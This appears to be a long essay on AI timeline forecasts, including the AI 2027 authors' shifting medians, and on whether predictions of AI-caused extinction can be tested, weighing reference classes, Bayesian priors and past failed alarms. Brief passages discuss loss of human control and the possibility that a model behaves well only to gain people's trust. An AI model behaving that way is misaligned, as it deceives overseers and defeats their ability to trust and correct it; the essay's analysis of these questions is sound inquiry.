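When Kokotajlo and his colleagues later gave dates after 2027, newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that they had never been confident about 2027. They thought it was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance that the AI they forecast would exist, were later.

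The evidence for this claim dates from before the prediction failed, although a failed prophet might make the same claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, reported that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 and that others on the team expected later dates. It said the scenario kept 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

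The details of the story were even less certain. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in the scenario. He and his co-authors could have foreseen that a vivid story with a year in its title would probably sound more confident than they were.

The table tracks Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. "Expert-level AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. It has a "superhuman researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

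| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Expert-level AI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Expert-level AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
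| | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate had already moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, so his dates have not stayed 15 to 25 years away.

The two men gave reasons for most of these changes, and some of those reasons came from critics. In 2025 an outsider writing as titotal found mistakes in the group's forecasting model. The group agreed that a graph it had posted did not show the model's typical results, and it dropped one of its arguments. That July, Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In August, Kokotajlo endorsed an assessment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had seen a case for a great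 leap in AI that year, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he found that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shift towards earlier dates to AI systems improving at programming faster than the group had expected. METR, a research group, measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

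By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) felt "somewhat more confident" because three different methods gave similar dates. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also showed how unsure they were. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Such a wide range is honest, but almost nothing in the next few years could show it to be wrong. Kokotajlo took a bigger risk by giving a 90 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030.

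Less than three months later, the group announced that its model had been wrong. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at less than 4 per cent. They said so near the top of the post and discussed what might have gone wrong.

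The forecasters were right to publish their error, but its size suggests that their August confidence was misplaced. They may also have revised too quickly. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and the new forecast came out five days after METR's report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic had blacked out the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. People who already expect an intelligence explosion may more readily accept a report they cannot check. The forecasters took no obvious pleasure in the new forecast, though, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

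There is little sign that anyone drove out doubters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, responded in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman researcher in 2027 was less than 50 per cent likely and that some people were overreacting. He also complained that forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, predicts that events will have clearly proved Anthropic wrong by the middle of 2027.

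The AI Futures Project also grades its own scenario, which invites bias. In August it judged that reality was moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, had objected to an earlier grade of 65 per cent because that grade depended heavily on test scores and the construction of data centres. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the project's own estimate of that was 17 per cent of what it had predicted. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors pointed out in reply that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

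The AI Futures Project's August update admits several misses, such as a Chinese national AI effort that has not appeared. Its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it was using. The team wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may well be right, but this is the closest the update comes to explaining away a failure.

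### Who was most wrong about AI?

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a careers organisation for effective altruists, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they promised within six months took six to 18.

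Some of the errors were very large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

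Todd lists his own mistakes too. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. He also gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a great mathematical problem by December 2027. He may have overestimated revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Outsiders with no emotional stake made worse forecasts than the futurists, which suggests that the futurists' expectations didn't come only from hope or dread. However, Todd sympathises with the futurists and chose what to score, and most of his measures are of AI's test performance or revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

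Other scorers have reached somewhat different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters as "overshooting", but says that as a group they have little reason to change their views because of it. Whether people expect too much or too little of AI evidently depends on the year and the forecasts being scored.

### Can a prediction of extinction fail?

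Hardly any of this tests the prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone. The prediction usually has no date, and after each year without a catastrophe, its proponents can say that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. If it came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint, that people who fear AI cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong.

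The prediction that a superintelligence is bound to kill people could in principle be disproved if people lived alongside one for 50 years. But nobody could use that test to decide whether to build one, because the test requires building it first.

Some people have begun to give dates for their predictions. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, that won't refute Christiano, because he spoke only of a chance. He also gave no number, and "reasonable" could mean 5 per cent or 40. If he and others gave numbers for many such events, we could check whether the events happened about as often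 as they expected.

It is also unclear what would count as losing control of AI. In November 2026 Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer control its future within three to 12 months. Someone replied by asking if people had already lost control three months ago. If nobody can see the predicted catastrophe, nobody can show that the prediction failed. The Adventists kept the date of 1844 in this way, by tying it to an unseen event. Kokotajlo's November 2020 estimate has the same weakness because it was for a "point of no return" that people might pass without noticing.

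The best reply to the objection is that a prediction of extinction has intermediate steps, many of which can be publicly proved wrong. In the August update, Kokotajlo says he writes down in detail how he thinks the future will go, waits, checks whether events are following the story, and then adjusts its timeline. In 2025 he moved his dates later when progress seemed slow, so the method can turn up evidence against his expectations as well as for them.

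But most of the steps tested so far concern how capable AI will become and how soon, and provide much less evidence about whether it will turn against people. Even the link between test scores and human-level AI is uncertain. Epoch AI observes that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how near human-level AI is, because one thinks the tests measure little that matters.

To test the later steps, people who expect extinction would have to say in advance which results would make them less worried. One such result could be that successive models do what their makers intend, even when they could get away with doing something else. This would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a clever model might behave well only to gain people's trust. But it must still count for something, because if seeing bad behaviour would raise the estimated probability of disaster,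 not seeing it must lower that estimate at least slightly. Someone who takes bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deception has made the prediction impossible to refute.

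## Does resemblance to religion make a prediction less likely to be true?

A prediction that resembles a religious one can still come true, but many critics treat the resemblance as a reason for doubt. They argue that futurist ideas come from Christianity, that people believe them because they fear death or want meaning, and that earlier prophecies of a new world all failed. The argument from past failures is the strongest, but how much doubt it justifies depends on which failures one counts.

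### Ideas with religious ancestors

The hope of perfecting human life through technology would not be false merely because it descended from medieval Christianity, though David Noble may well be right that it did. Judging a belief only by its origin is what the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy. For example, a smoker might object to smoking bans today because the Nazis introduced such bans. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that this objection fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and none of it depends on the Nazis. *Logic Lesson*, from the Christian group Reasons to Believe, makes the same point about astronomy, whose first practitioners were also astrologers.

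Spaceflight is a closer comparison. The religious thinker Nikolai Fedorov hoped that science would take people into space and raise the dead. He inspired Russian rocket scientists, whose rockets later reached orbit, but nobody has raised the dead. Both hopes came from Fedorov, so nobody in 1900 could have used their origin to predict which would come true.

A claim's origin matters more when people have to take someone's word for it. According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, a known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar's argument is as good as its premises and logic. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the related example of people who trusted a move by the chess computer Deep Blue. They could not check all the possible games, so they had to rely on what they knew about how the program chose its moves.

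Someone who believes in a 10 per cent chance of extinction because a researcher said so is in much the same position. They could reasonably ask how the researcher arrived at the number, and give it less weight if it came mainly from friends or a childhood faith. Someone who has studied I. J. Good's argument and checked its premises has less need to ask. In practice, the two cases are hard to separate because few people can judge every premise for themselves.

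The philosopher Kevin Klement argues that reasoning from a belief's origin is much more likely to be sound when it supports the belief than when it counts against it. If a man expects rain because of his horoscope, he has no good reason to expect it, but it may still rain, and his horoscope doesn't change the chance given in the weather forecast. Similarly, if someone believes in superintelligence only because the idea replaced a lost belief in God, that person's confidence is worthless as evidence, but it doesn't change the evidence anyone else has.

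### Fear of death and the wish for meaning

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. One of the best known about AI comes from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought the talk to new readers. Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He says believers imagine building an equivalent of God instead of starting with one, which lets even committed atheists have "the comforts of faith".

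Cegłowski remarks that no other belief system offers as many kinds of immortality as belief in superintelligence, and he counts four. A superintelligence is supposed to be able to keep people's bodies young, scan their brains into a computer, or reconstruct the dead from recordings and other people's memories. If the world is already a simulation, the superintelligence could also persuade whoever runs the simulation to restore people's backups.

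An explanation of this sort may or may not undermine a belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of a person who thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief, but it is also a good reason for it. A fear of death can cause a belief in uploading without being any reason for it. To debunk the belief, a critic therefore has to show that it comes from the fear and not from the believer's stated reasons. Even then, the belief could be true, because the critic has shown only that it lacks support.

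One useful test is whether people would keep believing a prediction if the evidence changed. A man who expects to live for centuries and ignores every failed drug trial probably would. Geoffrey Hinton changed his forecast as AI improved, so he seems to have responded to evidence, regardless of how he feels about death.

Cegłowski's explanation fits the hope of immortality quite well. It fits much less well with the belief that AI will soon kill everyone, which is no comfort to a person afraid of dying. He answers that such believers get to see themselves as a few heroes on whom the fate of the universe depends. That is probably part of the appeal for some of them, but people can enjoy feeling heroic about a real danger, as firefighters may. And an explanation that covers both hope and dread does little to show which of them is justified.

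Sceptics have motives too. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) warns readers about their own reasoning on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, because "we have every incentive to disbelieve" its arguments. If the book were right, people might have to give up a useful technology, a career or a large investment, and live with the thought that their children may not grow up. Fear of death explains dismissing the warning at least as well as it explains believing it.

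One experiment in *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* tested scientific explanations that trace a belief to an abnormality in how the mind works. Participants were more sceptical of these explanations when they concerned their own beliefs, and less sceptical when they concerned beliefs they opposed. "They joined a cult" is an explanation of this kind, so people who already reject warnings about AI may find it more convincing than they should.

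Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by calling those who disagree biased. They would presumably need some reason to think they are less biased than their opponents. Few critics of futurism offer such a reason, and few futurists who say that sceptics are in denial offer one either.

If we rejected every belief with an accidental cause, we would have few left. The philosopher G. A. Cohen admitted that he accepted a well-known distinction in the philosophy of language partly because he had studied at Oxford rather than Harvard. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* mentions his case and Amia Srinivasan's claim that debunking arguments are always self-defeating. That claim may be too strong, because a motive is still a good reason to check a belief more carefully. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked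 whether futurists chose their predicted dates to fit their own lifespans and found no sign of it.

### A success rate of zero

People who plan something tend to be too optimistic, and looking at similar past cases often corrects this. Psychologists call this the "outside view", while the "inside view" works from the details of the present case. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline. Focusing on details can make predictions even more optimistic. In another experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

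A LessWrong user called taw applied this method to the forum's own beliefs. Many people have believed in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil, and taw put their success rate at 0 per cent. He or she gave the same rate to promises of eternal life and beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, and so considered the singularity, cryonics and superhuman AI all very unlikely, however good the arguments for them sounded.

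But taw did not list the cases, and the figure of zero is doubtful. Forum members replied that the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world by any reasonable standard. Few people had predicted it, however, so it shows that the world can change completely but not that predictions of such change are reliable. Technology movements have a mixed record. Spaceflight enthusiasts were right that rockets would take people to the Moon, but no one has built Gerard O'Neill's space colonies or Eric Drexler's self-copying machines.

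The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes, pointed out in 1949 that a single event belongs to many reference classes, and that each may give a different probability. Yudkowsky centred his reply to taw, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, on this problem. He accepted the experiments about essays because one student's essays are much alike, so the earlier ones are a good guide to the next. A self-improving AI has far less in common with the Book of Daniel than those essays have with each other. When the possible classes differ this much, he argued, people choose the one that gives the answer they already believe, and so assume their conclusion. He called the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis".

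To show how easy it is to choose a reference class that supports one's conclusion, Yudkowsky grouped AI with the origin of life and the beginning of design by human minds. Both changed everything, so by that comparison anyone who expects the future to be much like the past will look foolish. He did not want people to rely on this class either, and preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

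His objection is good, but reasoning about causes can also go badly wrong. According to Shariatmadari, Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A reader who can't check his reasoning about machines might sensibly give some weight to that failed prediction.

### Hanson's class and Kokotajlo's complaint

The economist Robin Hanson compared the singularity with past changes in the speed of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. After farming began, the number of farmers doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast, in less time than the old economy took to double.

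Hanson concluded that if another such change followed the pattern, the economy would soon double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months, which is still very fast.) He thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human mental work. He did not expect people to become immortal gods or victims of the machines, so his forecast has little of the drama that critics associate with religion.

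His class has few members, because the evidence for changes before farming is very speculative. The pattern is also open to dispute. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the same economic historian, Bradford DeLong, shows the time world output took to double falling from 1,000 years to 600, then 200, 100 and eventually 15 years in the doubling that ended in 1975. Since then it has risen to 20 years or more. On this reading, growth accelerated over many centuries and then stopped accelerating, so there may be no sudden jumps to extrapolate from.

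Hanson and taw were also answering different questions. Hanson counted transformations, while taw counted people who had predicted them. Great changes could happen fairly often even if the people who predict them are nearly always wrong.

In 2005 Hanson had suggested a class that would bring the two together. Researchers could collect cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing similar had ever happened, then check how often the event occurred. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find when he chose that class, and that anyone collecting cases would remember the ones that suited them. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. A neutral researcher could reduce bias in choosing cases by setting the rules before looking for them. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky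 had unfairly accused him of trying to end the argument, and said he had spent a great deal of time discussing the details.

Another suggestion, in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, is to combine several classes into a narrower one. For AI, this class might consist of predictions of a great transformation that depend on an existing technology and that leading experts in the field take seriously. It would be more relevant than taw's class but contain far fewer cases.

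Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, complained that people had started to use "outside view" for almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for someone's bias, and feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult. He guessed that only a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class of similar cases. He argued that the experiments support counting such cases, and that people were using the term to give the same credibility to methods the experiments had not tested. He wanted everyone to drop the term and name the method they were using. One critic replied that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases, which may also be true.

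Cegłowski's talk contains a good example of the looser use. He imagines visitors in strange robes who live in a remote compound and speak in unison. They argue that a UFO will arrive in two years, and the listener cannot refute them. Cegłowski says the listener should dismiss the argument anyway, because everything about the visitors suggests a cult. This is sensible advice for people who know they are easily taken in by clever arguments. But he bases it on a judgement about the visitors, not on a count of past cases. It also works less well for AI than it did in 2016, because the people giving the warning now include Nobel laureates and the heads of large companies.

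### How much can a poor record prove?

A calculation shows how past failures and new evidence combine. All the numbers in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose people have predicted a new world 100 times and always been wrong. The next prediction should still get a probability above zero, because 100 failures do not make success impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the probability in such cases as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. With no successes in 100 attempts, that gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent. This is the prior, the probability before considering evidence about the particular prediction.

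Next, suppose that the evidence about AI is 50 times likelier if the prediction is true than if it is false. One would expect to see such evidence in, say, half of the cases where a prediction like this is true, but in only 1 per cent of those where it is false. Bayes' theorem says how to combine it with the prior:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the prediction is true

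A prior of 1/102 means odds of 1 to 101. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 101, a probability of 50/151, or about 33 per cent. Someone who chose a different reference class and began with a prior of 10 per cent would have odds of 1 to 9. The same evidence would raise those odds to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 per cent.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the prediction is true | Result from a prior of 1/102 | Result from a prior of 10% |
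|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help either way) | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 36% |
| 50 | 33% | 85% |
| 500 | 83% | 98% |

When the evidence is moderately strong, the choice of reference class decides whether a person ends up doubtful or fairly convinced, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still reasonably disagree about the prediction. The choice matters much less when the evidence is very strong. A poor record is therefore a good reason for critics to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing to consider that evidence.

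The prior also depends on how one counts the cases. Laplace's rule treats them as separate trials with the same unknown chance of success, but a hundred sects that all took their expectations from the Book of Revelation are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Under this rule, eight failures and no successes give a prior of 10 per cent. That is higher than 1/102 only because eight cases provide less evidence than a hundred, and it isn't evidence that such predictions often succeed.

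The strength of the evidence also depends on the prediction. The claim that machines can match human experts now has strong direct support, so a factor of 50 may be too low for it. The evidence that a superintelligence will kill everyone is mostly indirect, so 50 may be too high for that claim.

The same method can measure how much a resemblance to religion should lower a prediction's probability. Resembling a religious prophecy counts against a prediction only if false predictions resemble prophecies more often than true ones do. If 60 per cent of false predictions and 30 per cent of true ones did, the resemblance would halve the odds, and a prediction with a probability of 10 per cent would fall to about 5. The real difference could well be smaller, since almost any forecast of enormous change describes the end of an old world and the beginning of a new one. In H. G. Wells's novel *The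 World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the great cities and a peaceful world government follows. The plot resembles a religious apocalypse, yet atomic bombs did destroy two cities 31 years later, although no world government has followed.

Critics who give AI predictions a low prior by grouping them with failed prophecies have already counted the resemblance to religion, so they cannot count it again to lower the probability further.

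### The forecast that nobody could record

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone looking back will therefore find that every such prediction failed, whether humanity was safe all along or very lucky. Some people who fear AI conclude that these failures are no evidence of safety.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning works. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of many expert marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By analogy, humanity's long survival may be evidence that the dangers were small, even though nobody could have observed human extinction.

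Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to disasters that would have left no survivors. Plenty of people would have lived to record a worldwide famine in the 1970s or a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions, and neither happened, so those failed predictions still count. The argument also gives no positive reason to expect extinction, because all it does is discount some failed predictions.

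### Bombers, famine and the ozone layer

Secular alarms about technology may be a better reference class for AI risk than religious prophecies, which usually promise a better world after the disaster. Ben Landau-Taylor surveys these alarms in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. He finds that before the First World War there was hardly any popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation, and that there has been a series of such fears since. He says people usually wait 20 or 30 years for a predicted apocalypse and then lose interest, without ever declaring that they no longer expect it.

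Politicians between the wars feared bombers. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament in the 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Bombers did destroy cities, but the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population. Landau-Taylor puts the toll of the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets, at about the same share. Baldwin's forecast doesn't fit a simple count of successes and failures, because he was right about the weapon but wrong about the end of civilisation.

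Overpopulation is the critics' favourite example. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply. *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), by a historian, calls his logic "ironclad" but finds that his premises were false. It expects the population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation within a decade or so, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025). The famines he expected did not come. Neither man's argument was religious, so the failure of their predictions is a warning about neat arguments with untested premises, including some about AI.

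Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* blames the alarm about overpopulation for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and compares Ehrlich with Yudkowsky. The version on Human Progress quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people admit that their reason for expecting it to end was wrong. This is a fair question for anyone who predicts a catastrophe. But a cruel response to a warning does not show that the danger was imaginary, and Ehrlich's errors about food are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

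Other warnings failed to come true at least partly because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemist Sherwood Rowland, who had found that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, told his wife that his work was going well but seemed to mean "the end of the world". Governments later agreed to phase the gases out, and manufacturers replaced them. It would be odd to count his remark against him, though Human Progress lists it among the era's gloomy predictions. Rich countries also made industry clean up much of its smoke and waste in the 1970s, soon after *The Limits to Growth* (1972) had warned that pollution could poison the world. The same book predicted shortages of metals and fuel, but Landau-Taylor says that both are now far more abundant. Ordinary industry seems to have solved that problem without any need for the warning.

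Nuclear war is the hardest case to judge. It has not destroyed civilisation, but a few decades of peace between the nuclear powers are weak evidence that it couldn't have. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, there would have been a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Treaties and deterrence may have reduced the risk, and people supported both partly because of the warnings. Landau-Taylor thinks scientists exaggerated the likely effects, particularly "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some climate scientists still defend that prediction.

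Critics who rely on past false alarms also tend to leave out cases in which people worried too little. Shariatmadari's review mentions leaded petrol and Chernobyl alongside Malthus, and one could add tobacco and the first weeks of COVID-19. These cases show that a few alarms, picked because they failed, cannot establish how often alarms in general are wrong. They do not show that warnings of extinction are reliable, because none of them threatened to end humanity.

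Landau-Taylor himself does not think the record settles the question about AI. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits and watch for the step from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon", where he thinks past alarms went wrong. The technology of 2026 did not seem to him especially close to destroying civilisation, but he allowed that industrial technology might do so one day.

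Events may never show whether the prediction was true. If governments halted work on superintelligence and nobody died, Yudkowsky's institute could say the warning had worked, while its critics could count the warning as another failed prophecy.
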